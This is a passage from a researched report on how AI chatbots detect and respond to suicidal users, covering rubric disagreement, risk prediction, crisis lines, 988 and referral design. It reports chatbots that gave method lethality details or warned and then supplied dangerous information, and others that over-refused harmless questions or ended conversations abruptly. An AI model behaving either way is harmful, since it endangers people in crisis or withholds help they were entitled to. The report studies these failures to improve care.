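The psychiatrists' boundaries scale was confusing. A reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and includes no disclaimer fits neither description. A and C could both find support for their scores in the rubric, so its vague wording probably added to the disagreement even where the psychiatrists had real differences of principle.

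Clinicians can also give the same answer to a precise question while differing on principle. The DistressBench clinicians gave matching answers on 92.8% of the criteria about disclaimers, but kappa was 0.27 because replies met those criteria only about 5% of the time, as in the invented example above. These clinicians were deciding whether a reply contained a disclaimer. A yes-or-no question about that would not have settled how much a missing disclaimer mattered, which is what A and C were deciding.

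Rein and colleagues found the lowest raw agreement, 75%, on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. They checked, and neither subtle messages nor loosely worded criteria explained this. The likely cause was that the instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could simply act on it. The researchers regard this as a gap they can fix. They probably can, but someone will have to choose a standard, and clinicians who prefer the other one will then be scoring by a rule they disagree with.

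In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two clinical psychology trainees on the research team labelled 94 user messages. Their agreement on whether the reply needed a crisis resource had a kappa of 0.59. One dispute was about whether self-injury without suicidal intent should count. One trainee decided in writing that it should, and this became a rule. The more experienced trainee's label was the final one for 52 of the 94 messages. The researchers warn against treating their rules as broadly agreed clinical judgement.

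Clinicians may agree more about how much danger a message shows than about how to answer it. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters sorted 20 posts into four levels of suicide risk. Each pair of raters differed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level, but 20 posts are too few to settle the question.

Missing information may be a third cause of disagreement. Expert B told the interviewers that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and that two raters may imagine different people. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined verdicts by 186 physicians on chatbot replies about general medicine. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But this effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

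In the same analysis, the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation, which is some evidence against the idea that some doctors are generally stricter than others. But a physician who is strict about referrals and relaxed about tone would look average on that measure, so different standards could still explain part of the rest.

Vague scales therefore explain much of the gap between the psychiatrists' results and the better ones. They explain less well why VERA-MH's trained clinicians, who used detailed definitions, still disagreed so often about guiding people to human care. Bentley and colleagues suggest that the rubric may need more work on this point, but clinicians' standards are also known to differ here.

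### Why agreement does not prove a rubric right

If a rubric's only rule were that the reply must be a hard stop, clinicians would agree almost perfectly on which replies met it, because anyone can check that. Supporters of the engagement view would still think the rubric rewarded bad care.

Real rubrics can have the same problem on a smaller scale. DistressBench has a disclaimer criterion for nearly every conversation because the drafting model's instructions listed disclaimers as a fixed category. Clinicians who revised the drafts cut disclaimers to about 5% of the total weight. High agreement about whether a reply contains a disclaimer is not evidence that a suicidal person needs to read one.

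Rein and colleagues also compared their criteria with clinicians' judgements of whether they would have sent each reply. Replies that clinicians would have sent met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and those they would not have sent met 58.2%. The criteria reflect some of what clinicians value, but leave out much of what makes them willing to send a reply.

The agreement between VERA-MH's judge and its clinicians has a similar limit, because both used the same rubric. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that no universal guidelines exist for what a chatbot must do about suicide risk, and they based the rubric on research, clinical guidance and outside consultation. If the rubric requires too much or too little referral, the judge and the clinicians will make the same mistake. Detecting this mistake would require following real users to see whether high-scoring replies lead more of them to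 get help and stay safe.

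## Judging the danger from what a user writes

A rubric for replies only helps once some system has detected that a user may be in danger. Psychiatric researchers have tried for more than half a century to predict which patients will die by suicide, with little success. A chatbot faces the same obstacles and has less information.

### Why clinicians can't predict suicide

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies that followed people over time to test whether risk factors such as mental illness or earlier suicidal behaviour predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. No category of risk factor predicted these outcomes much better than chance, and prediction had not improved in 50 years. Past attempts may be the strongest predictor, but they are still a weak one.

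Clinicians rarely rely on one factor, so it is fairer to test several together. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that combined at least two factors to identify high-risk patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The label is therefore informative, but about 19 in 20 of the patients who received it did not die by suicide, and 44% of those who did had not been labelled high-risk. Large and colleagues also found signs of publication bias towards stronger results, so the label may be less accurate than these figures suggest.

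Clinicians' own judgement is no better, according to Teismann, Janssen and Heering's review, *Suicide risk assessment* (2026). They cite a meta-analysis of patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, in which clinicians had judged 70% of those who later injured themselves to be not at risk. About 80% of the patients judged high-risk did not injure themselves.

The main obstacle is that suicide is rare, especially over short periods. Teismann and colleagues illustrated this with patients who had just left psychiatric hospitals, a group at unusually high risk. They applied the error rates from the 2016 meta-analysis to published suicide rates. In that meta-analysis, 56% of patients who died by suicide had been labeled high-risk, as had 21% of those who did not.

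| Period after discharge | False alarms for each correct prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 77 |
| 1 month | about 220 |
| 1 week | about 660 |
| 1 day | about 4,600 |

These figures are modelled, and the single-day figure is very rough. But a chatbot has to respond to what may happen tonight, and most of its users are at far lower risk than these patients.

Suicide is hard to predict from what people disclose, and not only because it is rare. More than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't tell anyone. Between 11% and 17% of people who attempt suicide report having had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. People who do have suicidal thoughts are still very unlikely to die by suicide. Across 29 studies pooled in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, 1.7% of people with suicidal ideation died by suicide over about nine years. Among those outside psychiatric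 care, the figure was 0.3%.

### The dispute over risk scales

In response to this record, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises clinicians not to predict suicide using scales or labels of low, medium and high risk. Its guideline *Self-harm* (2024), first published in 2022, also advises against using them to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. NICE wants the assessment to focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. It still expects staff to judge urgency, for example by quickly establishing whether there is immediate concern about someone's safety.

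In 2025, NHS England extended this advice to all mental health practitioners in England. Its guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable" and notes that clinicians had judged four in five of the mental health patients who died by suicide to be at low or no risk at their last contact.

Risk ratings can be informative despite that figure. Suppose clinicians rate 95% of all patients as low or no risk, and 80% of suicides occur in that group. The remaining 5% of patients would account for 20% of suicides, so a patient rated at higher risk would be almost five times as likely to die by suicide as one rated low or no risk. A better objection to the ratings is that a low one can lead staff to do too little for someone who needs help.

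Some researchers think NICE went too far. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, point out that its evidence review included only two studies, which compared how accurately different kinds of staff judged risk. Neither tested whether using a tool changed patients' outcomes. The committee relied mostly on its own experience and feared that services would use scales to deny care. But clinicians also deny care without scales, and nobody knows whether denials are more common with scales or without them. In the United States, a 2024 guideline from the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense treats screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care, but leaves open whether prediction models reduce suicides.

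Fazel helped develop some of these tools, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the criticism of NICE's evidence is sound. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also oppose using tools before researchers have validated them and tested their effects.

One of those tools, OxMIS, estimates the risk of suicide within a year for people with severe mental illness. In the validation study, *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness*, a 1% cut-off placed 74% of 16,387 patients in the low-risk group, which could spare clinicians many longer assessments. But only about 2% of the high-risk group died by suicide within the year, and 62 of the 139 patients who died by suicide were in the low-risk group. Partly for this reason, the developers removed the risk categories from their online calculator.

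A chatbot developer can't settle this dispute and doesn't need to, because even defenders of validated clinical tools would not expect them to work on a few typed messages from a stranger. A chatbot can instead judge how serious the person's present state appears to be, which Teismann and colleagues call a severity-based approach. They compare it to the way doctors treat chest pain, responding in proportion to the symptoms without first calculating who will die. Similarly, a stated plan for tonight calls for a faster and firmer reply than a passing wish to be dead, even though most people in either state will survive.

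The same review acknowledges that this doesn't remove the statistical problem. Most people who are severely suicidal will not die soon, and some people who do die soon will have seemed less severely suicidal. Severity is therefore a good guide to how much help to offer, but a poor reason to withhold help or force it on someone.

### What a flag can justify

A classifier has an easier task than predicting suicide, because it only has to label what a user has already written. It still has to find something rare. Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and suppose that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both error rates are invented. Among a million users, the results would be:

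| | Users who express planning or intent | All other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 1,425 ÷ 11,410, or 12.5%. Catching every true case would raise it only to about 13%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of other users would raise it to about 59%, so a developer who wants more reliable flags should reduce false alarms first.

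A true case here is a disclosure, and very few disclosures precede a death. At the suicide rate among people with suicidal ideation in the pooled studies, about 24 of the 1,425 users would die by suicide over nine years. The real number could be higher, because planning and intent are more serious than ideation alone. But no classifier could identify those people from the text or predict which week they would be in danger.

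There are about seven wrong flags for every correct one, so a response to a flag is worthwhile only if it helps one suicidal person more than it harms seven others. A gentle question easily passes this test. Sending the police does not, because for every person who had disclosed suicidal intent, officers would also go to seven homes where nobody had. Most of the people who had disclosed it would be in no immediate danger.

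With 1.2 billion weekly users, the same error rates would produce about 12 million wrong flags a week, some of them for novelists or people grieving a relative's suicide. Even a question could bother these users, so it should be brief and kind, and the chatbot should return to the original request if the user says no.

The answers also improve the estimate. Suppose, again with invented rates, that 80% of the flagged users who are suicidal say yes when the chatbot asks, as do 2% of those flagged by mistake. Then 1,140 suicidal users and about 200 others say yes, so precision rises from 12.5% to 85%. At that level the chatbot can reasonably offer help much more insistently. But 85% is the chance that a user who says yes is suicidal, not the chance that they will act tonight. The other 285 suicidal users say no, so the chatbot should stay alert to later signs even after a denial.

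### Asking about suicide

Reviews of the research have not found that asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head, as many professionals have feared it would. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation* (Dazzi and colleagues, 2014) found no study in which asking significantly increased suicidal ideation. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, likewise found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies and found a slight fall in suicidal ideation, of about an eighth of a standard deviation, and a lower likelihood of suicidal behaviour.

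In a randomised school trial led by Gould, described in *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents*, students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal ideation than students who did not. Among students with depression, substance use or a past attempt, those who answered the questions were less distressed afterwards. Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine, summarises a randomised trial of asking primary care patients about suicide. Similar shares of the two groups (28.0% and 24.1%) later said they had felt that life was not worth living. But the trial was only large enough to detect a 50% increase in suicidal ideation, so it could have missed a smaller one.

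*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a published reply to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can rule out harm to a particular person. That is true, but not asking could also cause harm. A more serious limitation for developers is that these studies tested questions from researchers and clinicians. A chatbot's question may have a different effect, especially if the user receives nothing useful after answering.

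Some evidence also suggests that computer models judge free text better when people have been asked directly about suicidality. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, language-based models used adults' written answers to estimate how much support they needed. A model that used fewer answers tended to miss suicidality, and adding an explicit question about it significantly improved the estimates. Part of that improvement probably came from the study's design, because the therapists whose ratings served as the standard had rated each person's suicidality just before rating their need for support.

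The clearest question is "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" NHS England suggests a softer version: "Many people have thoughts about ending their lives. Is this something you've experienced?" People who feel ashamed may find it easier to say yes to this version. A practitioner can ask "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" to hear more.

Some questions make it harder for a person to answer honestly. "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?" encourages them to say no. "Can you keep yourself safe?" reveals little and makes the person responsible for reassuring the practitioner. A chatbot trained to be agreeable may be especially likely to ask such questions because they sound considerate.

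It is harder to decide whether a chatbot should also ask about plans and timing. The user's answers can indicate what they need next, since someone who may act tonight needs company now, while someone with a recurring wish to be dead may be better served by help finding a therapist. NHS England accepts questions about intent and plans only as part of a wider conversation.

The case against asking about a plan is that a chatbot can do less with the answer than a clinician can. The question can lead the user to describe a method in detail, which would take the conversation towards information that the chatbot must refuse to give. The answer may also be false or soon out of date.

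A sensible compromise would be to ask about timing but not about other details of the plan. The chatbot could ask, "Do you think you might act on this tonight?" and then ask the person to move away from anything they might use to hurt themselves, without asking what it is. The reply should be more urgent if the person says yes, but it should be just as attentive if they say no, because suicidal impulses can change within minutes.

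### Hints and requests for information

Direct questions are only useful if the chatbot detects when to ask them. Early tests showed that chatbots handled the most obvious cases well and much of the rest inconsistently. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study that McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published in August 2025. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and recorded how often each chatbot gave specific information.

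| Clinicians' rating of the question | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High risk | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high risk | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refused every question in the most dangerous category. HealthDay (2025) reported that they did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. They made mistakes both in what they answered and in what they refused. ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions about how lethal different methods were, while Gemini often refused to give harmless statistics. ChatGPT frequently refused to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and when it did refer users to a hotline, it gave an outdated number.

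These results date from late 2024, and the companies have since replaced the models tested. The test also used single questions with no surrounding conversation. The researchers suspected that particular words, rather than an understanding of the situation, had triggered some refusals. A chatbot could score perfectly on this test and still fail to detect that the person asking was suicidal.

People often reveal a desire for suicide indirectly. According to one psychological theory, this desire grows when people feel both that they burden others and that they don't belong. Saltz and Leibowicz list statements of these feelings among the implicit signals that a chatbot might look for. But such statements are weak predictors on their own. Teismann and colleagues report that the theory's effects are real but small, and many people who feel like a burden are not suicidal.

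Context can make a hint much stronger. Suppose a user writes that his family would cope better without him, and twenty messages later asks how to find a new home for his dog. Either message alone has many innocent explanations, but together they justify asking whether he is thinking of killing himself. If he is giving up the dog because he is moving abroad, he can say so in a few seconds.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models still struggle when signs of suicide risk are subtle. Mpathic, a company in Seattle, tested six major models on 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reported in May that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. AI labs pay Mpathic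 to improve their models' behaviour in such conversations, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems it can help fix. But researchers without that interest found a similar weakness.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) tested five models on about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets. One of them, gpt-4o-mini, also scored all the replies, including its own, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Most replies scored well. On messages that showed suicidal ideation, gpt-5-nano gave harmful replies 0.35% of the time and grok-4-fast 6.40%. All five models had trouble with indirect or ambiguous messages and with unexplained requests for dangerous information. Some replies gave a brief warning and then supplied the information.

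The test probably makes current products look worse than they are. It used mostly small, inexpensive models without the protections of a consumer app, and it gave them one message at a time, with no conversation history. The finding about indirect messages is qualitative, so it doesn't show how much more often the models failed on them.

Models often gave a neutral, factual answer to a message they could label as a sign of crisis. Developers won't fix this with a better classifier unless its output affects the reply. When a request for dangerous information might come from someone in crisis, the chatbot should withhold the information and ask about suicide. It can ask and still help if the request is harmless in itself, like the one about the dog.

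## Referring the user to human help

When a user confirms that they are thinking of suicide, the chatbot should offer a way to reach a person. Some ways of doing this leave nearly all the work to the user, who may be in too much pain to think about much else.

### From a banner to a handoff

| Form of referral | What the user gets | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Banner | A notice beside the chat that lists helplines | Notice it, choose a service, leave the chat and start again with a stranger |
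| Number in the reply | Contact details in the chatbot's own message | Decide to call or text, then explain everything again |
| Hard stop | A number and a refusal to continue | The same, but with no company while deciding |
| Crisis chat button | A link that opens a chat with a crisis line | Press it, answer any opening questions, wait, and type the story again |
| Warm handoff | A crisis worker, whom the first helper brings into the conversation | Agree to it and keep talking |

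Search engines have shown crisis numbers for more than a decade, and most chatbot referrals still work much the same way. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected suicidal users directly with human support.

A long list of contacts can leave a person with a lot to decide. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce a chatbot reply that lists 988, a text line, a service for LGBTQ young people and an international directory, then suggests several kinds of people the user might talk to. Someone in an acute crisis would probably do better with one suggestion.

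Ending the conversation outright can be worse. In *What Do AI Chatbots Have to Say for Themselves?*, Hepburn tested Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. When she made an explicit statement about suicide, the app ended the conversation and showed a pop-up with two resources. She had to click several times to reach either one, and the first was another AI.

### What happens on a crisis line

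Callers often seem better by the end of a call, but many do not. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018. In one, raters listened to 100 recorded calls to an Australian children's line and found a significant fall in suicidal thoughts, though 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end. In a study of 1,206 calls in Quebec, suicidal urgency fell in 16% of calls, rose in about 8% and stayed the same in 76%. Some callers whose urgency did not change may have had little to begin with.

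The strongest study in the review is a randomised trial by Gould and colleagues in the American network that later became 988. The network introduced a suicide intervention course at its centres in stages, so the researchers could compare counsellors who had taken it with those still waiting to take it. Observers listened silently to 1,507 calls. When the counsellor had taken the course, the odds that a caller became less suicidal during the call were 1.74 times as high. These callers were also more likely to become less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful.

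The trained counsellors talked more about the caller's reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying. They were no more likely than the other counsellors to ask about plans or past attempts, so the benefit probably came from how they talked with callers rather than from a more thorough assessment. The trial shows that better training improves calls, but not how much better a call is than no call.

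Some studies followed callers for longer. Kalafat and colleagues reached about half of 1,617 callers roughly two weeks later and found that their distress had fallen further, although 11.7% had had suicidal thoughts since the call. Some centres also ring suicidal callers back. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Gould's team in which 79% of people who received such calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. This is encouraging, but people who valued the calls were probably more likely to accept them and agree to an interview.

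Relief soon after a hotline call may lower the risk of later suicidal acts. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 1,656 young people in China for a year after they called a hotline. During that year, 278 reported a suicidal act and seven died by suicide. Those whose distress and intent had eased soon after the call were less likely to engage in a suicidal act, though they may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

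A user who is already typing may prefer to text. Hoffberg and colleagues found no studies of text lines, but Spahn and colleagues, who searched up to September 2025, found seven studies of text-based support. Suicidal thoughts or distress generally fell in these studies too, except in one of a moderated forum where suicidal people supported one another. Of the 106 users surveyed there, 12% felt worse afterwards. A chatbot should therefore refer people to trained responders rather than to an online community.

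The quality of crisis lines also varies. In 1,431 American calls from 2003 and 2004, about half the callers were never asked whether they were thinking of suicide, and in four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead. Standards may well have improved since then. In Californian calls from 2014, centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts 77% of the time, compared with 52% at other centres. A chatbot therefore has good reason to give American users 988 before an unfamiliar local hotline, which may be outside the network. Fewer than half of the country's hotline centres belonged to the 988 network in 2024, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

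### Why randomised evidence is scarce

Hoffberg and colleagues judged 80% of the studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, and only two of the studies were randomised trials. One trial recruited relatives and friends of suicidal men who would not seek help themselves. Neither trial compared suicidal people who spoke to a crisis line with similar people who did not.

The main obstacle to a trial of crisis lines is ethical, because researchers can't turn away half the suicidal people who call. Crisis lines also promise anonymity, which makes callers hard to find again. Suicide is rare even among callers at high risk. About 0.4% of the young Chinese callers died by suicide within a year. At that rate, a trial would need about 55,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% drop in suicides.

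Most researchers have compared the same crisis line callers before and after a call. But people tend to call at a very bad moment, and some would have felt better an hour later anyway. In many studies, researchers also left out the callers at highest risk or lost touch with most of the others. One Quebec study had results a week later for only 8.7% of its sample.

Comparing callers with everyone else can wrongly make a helpline look harmful. In one study, older people in Hong Kong who used a telephone helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of older people in general. Hoffberg and colleagues rated it the only study at low risk of bias, but they did not conclude that the helpline was harmful. People already at greater risk were more likely to use it.

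### Has 988 reduced suicides?

In July 2022 the United States replaced a ten-digit crisis number with 988 and spent heavily on the centres that answer it. Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues used earlier death records to project how many people would have died by suicide without the change. Between July 2022 and the end of 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, 11% fewer than the projected 39,901, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026).

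Shastri (2026) reported in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* that the researchers found no similar fall in England, which had no comparable new hotline. But Patel told the Harvard Gazette in *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) that the effect across all ages looked slight at first. The team found the large fall after dividing the data by age.

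The differences between states are harder to interpret. In the ten states where calls to 988 grew most, by about 146%, deaths in this age group fell by 18.2%. In the ten where calls grew least, by about 24%, deaths still fell by 10.6%. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, points out that states with higher uptake may also have invested more in other suicide prevention.

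A second evaluation, *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026), compared states by how many calls their own centres had failed to answer before 988 launched. The states that had missed the most calls improved most at answering them, but their suicide deaths did not fall detectably compared with other states. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-run reduction.

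Both findings could be correct. A comparison between states can't detect a benefit that every state shared, such as a number that people can remember in a crisis. And when a state's own centre doesn't answer, the call goes to a national backup centre, so part of the gain in these states was that callers reached a more local counsellor. Still, the second study is a good reason not to attribute the entire reduction of 4,372 deaths to 988. A chatbot can truthfully tell a user that many callers feel better after talking to someone, but it should not promise more than that.

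Demand for 988 is still growing. It now receives over 600,000 calls, texts and chats a month, and KFF puts the total since launch at 23.3 million. In May 2026, the share of calls answered within the caller's own state ranged from 62% in the District of Columbia to 99% in Mississippi and Rhode Island. Backup centres take many of the remaining calls, so overall answer rates are higher. About three in four call centres reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey.

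The services available through 988 also change. Until the Trump administration closed the service in July 2025, young LGBTQ callers could press 3 to reach counsellors who specialised in helping them. It received over 69,500 contacts in its last full month before closing, according to Georgetown CCF's *988 mental health crisis line evolves nationally states seek stable funding* (2025). The Congressional Equality Caucus' *CEC Celebrates Return of 988’s Specialized Services for LGBTQI+ Youth in Crisis* (2026) announced that the service reopened on 30 September 2026. KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) describes a quick return of users.

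It is less clear what transgender callers can expect from the restored 988 crisis line for LGBTQ+ youth. The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026) reports that when federal officials were asked about this, the health department cited "gender ideology extremism". A chatbot can mention the line to a young transgender user, but it shouldn't promise how they will be treated.

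### How many people follow a referral

A developer can count how many users tap a crisis line banner, but it can't see the call if a user reads the line's number on a laptop and dials it on a phone. Outsiders have even less data and can't work out what share of suicidal users contact the line a chatbot shows them.

Follow-up studies of crisis line callers give a rough idea of how often people act on a referral. Gould and colleagues interviewed 654 callers about two weeks after a counsellor had referred them to health care, and 41.9% had followed through. Kalafat and colleagues found that a third of the 392 callers referred to mental health services had made or kept an appointment.

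These rates don't transfer directly to chatbots. The callers had already phoned a stranger, so they may be more open to help than most chatbot users. But arranging an appointment takes much more effort than texting 988.

People were far more likely to follow a referral if they already had some connection to care. In Gould's study, 76.7% of callers who were in treatment used the mental health service they were referred to, compared with 26.1% of other callers. Insured callers were also more likely to use the service than uninsured callers (59.6% compared with 35.6%). The Veterans Crisis Line can refer callers into a health system that most of them already use, and most of the referred callers in a 2010 sample were seen in person within a week. A chatbot should therefore ask whether the user already has a therapist or doctor, because that person may be easier to contact than a new service.

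988 is free, so cost is mainly an obstacle to later treatment. The fear of police and hospitals described earlier can stop people from making the first call, and *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* also lists stigma and negative attitudes to seeking help as barriers. Many respondents to a recent survey about 988 worried about forced hospitalisation, according to Scientific American, although a 2024 white paper found that crisis lines rarely use active rescue.

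The fear of police has some basis. According to *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, calls to 911, the general emergency number, often bring police to people in mental health crises, and some of these visits end in arrests, injuries or shootings. People who don't know the difference between 911 and 988 may expect a call to 988 to do the same.

Others don't think of the 988 Lifeline. When Ueda-Ballmer surveyed adults under 50, far more named generative AI than the Lifeline as a possible source of support. Some of these people may first learn from a chatbot what a crisis line does.

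To test whether such explanations help, a developer could give every suicidal user the number, but ask a random half what might stop them from using it and respond to their answers. A day later, the developer could ask both groups whether they had contacted anyone.

### The case for warm handoffs

A warm handoff leaves the user fewer points at which to give up, because they don't have to find the service and a helper stays until someone answers. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Those adolescents had human helpers and were not necessarily suicidal, so the size of the benefit for a chatbot's users is unknown.

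A button that opens a crisis chat is the closest thing to a direct handoff to a counsellor that most developers could build quickly. On a Canadian suicide prevention platform that Spahn and colleagues describe, many people left when a screening form asked for personal information. A chatbot could keep some of these people from leaving by offering to write a two-sentence summary for the counsellor, which the user could edit or delete before sending. It should never forward the conversation without asking the user.

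Crisis lines would also need enough staff. An estimated 1.8 million people show suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT each week. If a fifth of them are in the United States and one in ten of those accepts a handoff (both fractions are invented), 988 would receive about 156,000 more contacts a month. That is more than a fifth of its current volume, and its centres are already short of staff. AI companies would therefore have to help fund crisis services, as Whiteside proposes, before handoffs on this scale begin. Otherwise, users would have to wait in a queue.

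### How referrals fail

The simplest mistake is to give a helpline number that doesn't work where the user is. For example, 988 works in the United States and Canada but not in the Philippines. A developer can choose a helpline from the user's approximate location, but a traveller or someone using a VPN may appear to be in the wrong country. The chatbot can guard against this by naming the country with the number ("If you're in Canada, you can text 988") and asking whether the user is somewhere else.

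Hotline numbers also go out of date. ChatGPT gave an old hotline number in the RAND tests described earlier, and its voice mode gave Hepburn the old ten-digit American number, which still connects to 988 but is harder to remember. When she then said outright that she wanted to end her life, the voice mode urged her to contact a hotline but didn't give a number. In a separate text chat, ChatGPT had offered 988 immediately. A developer has to test every mode of a product, and the safest source for a number is a directory that someone checks regularly, because a model's training data will contain old numbers for years.

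A chatbot can also fail by repeating a referral the user has refused, even if each message looks correct by itself. If a user explains that a hotline frightened her and the chatbot gives her the same hotline again, she may reasonably conclude that nobody is listening. The chatbot should acknowledge the refusal and suggest another source of help, such as a text service or a friend. It can mention the hotline again if the danger rises or her reason for refusing no longer applies.

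The opposite failure is to give the number once without following up. Safeguards weaken in long conversations, so a chatbot may return to ordinary talk, or say something harmful, when the user has not contacted anyone. One solution is for the system to keep a short record, separate from the model's replies, of what help the chatbot offered, what the user said about it, and whether the user reached anyone. The system can then prompt the model about an unfinished referral sixty messages later. A rubric that only checks whether a crisis number appeared would miss both failures.

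### Making the offer specific

"Please consider reaching out to a professional" leaves the user to work out whom to contact, how, and what to say. A better referral names one service and one small step, and then asks whether the person will take it. For an American user who has said that they are thinking of suicide, a chatbot might write:

> Would you be willing to text 988 now? It's free, and a trained counsellor will write back. You could start with "I'm thinking about suicide and I don't want to be alone tonight." You can keep writing to me while you wait. If something puts you off texting them, I'd like to hear what it is.

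Some evidence supports agreeing on a step. In the study by Kalafat and colleagues, about 460 of the callers reached for follow-up had started a plan of action with their counsellor, and only 35 of them had carried out none of it. Carrying out any part of a plan is a low standard, though, and the callers reported their own progress. The results in Quebec were less encouraging. A week after the call, 42% said they had done what they had promised and 40% said they had not.

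The question at the end gives the user a chance to object, and the chatbot can answer many objections truthfully.

| What the user says | What the chatbot can offer |
|---|---|
| "I can't afford help." | 988 costs nothing. Later treatment may cost money, and the counsellor can help look for affordable options. |
| "They'll send the police." | Crisis lines rarely send anyone without the caller's agreement, but it can happen. The user can ask at the start what would lead to it. |
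| "I can't talk, people will hear." | The user can text or use the online chat. |
| "I called once and it was awful." | Counsellors differ. The user could try again by text, or contact someone they already trust. |

If the user still refuses to contact a crisis line, the chatbot should not try to win the argument. It can ask who else they would be willing to have with them tonight and help write a message to that person. If the user agrees to contact the line, the chatbot should ask a few minutes later whether they got through. When researchers monitored ten Californian crisis centres in 2014, one put 26% of its callers on hold, and someone who has worked up the courage to call may take the wait as a sign that nobody wants to hear from them.

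## Continuing the conversation, and when that does harm

A user may keep typing after a chatbot offers a crisis line, either because she is waiting for a counsellor or because she has refused to contact one. Clinicians mostly agree on how a helper can use that time, but nearly all their evidence comes from trained human helpers, and long conversations with chatbots carry additional risks.

### A supportive exchange, step by step

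Suppose Dana, the invented user who wrote that she wouldn't be here after the weekend, is still typing. The chatbot could work through seven steps with her, sending one message at a time and waiting for her answer to each.

| Step | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| Name the danger | "You've decided you won't be here after the weekend. That sounds like suicide, and I'm taking it seriously." |
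| Ask | "Are you thinking of killing yourself? Do you think you might act on it tonight?" |
| Listen | "What was today like? When did it get this bad?" |
| Find what has kept her alive | "You've been through this before and you're still here. What helped you get through it?" |
| Build a safety plan | "Could we write down a few things for when it gets this bad? How do you usually know it's starting?" |
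| Put distance between her and dangerous means | "If there's anything near you that you might use to hurt yourself, could you put it out of reach? You don't need to tell me what it is." |
| Return to human help | "You said your sister thinks you're fine. Could we write her a message that tells her you aren't?" |

The order of these steps can change. If Dana says she may act tonight, the chatbot should ask her straight away to put anything she could use to harm herself out of reach and press harder for a person to be with her, and the written plan can wait.

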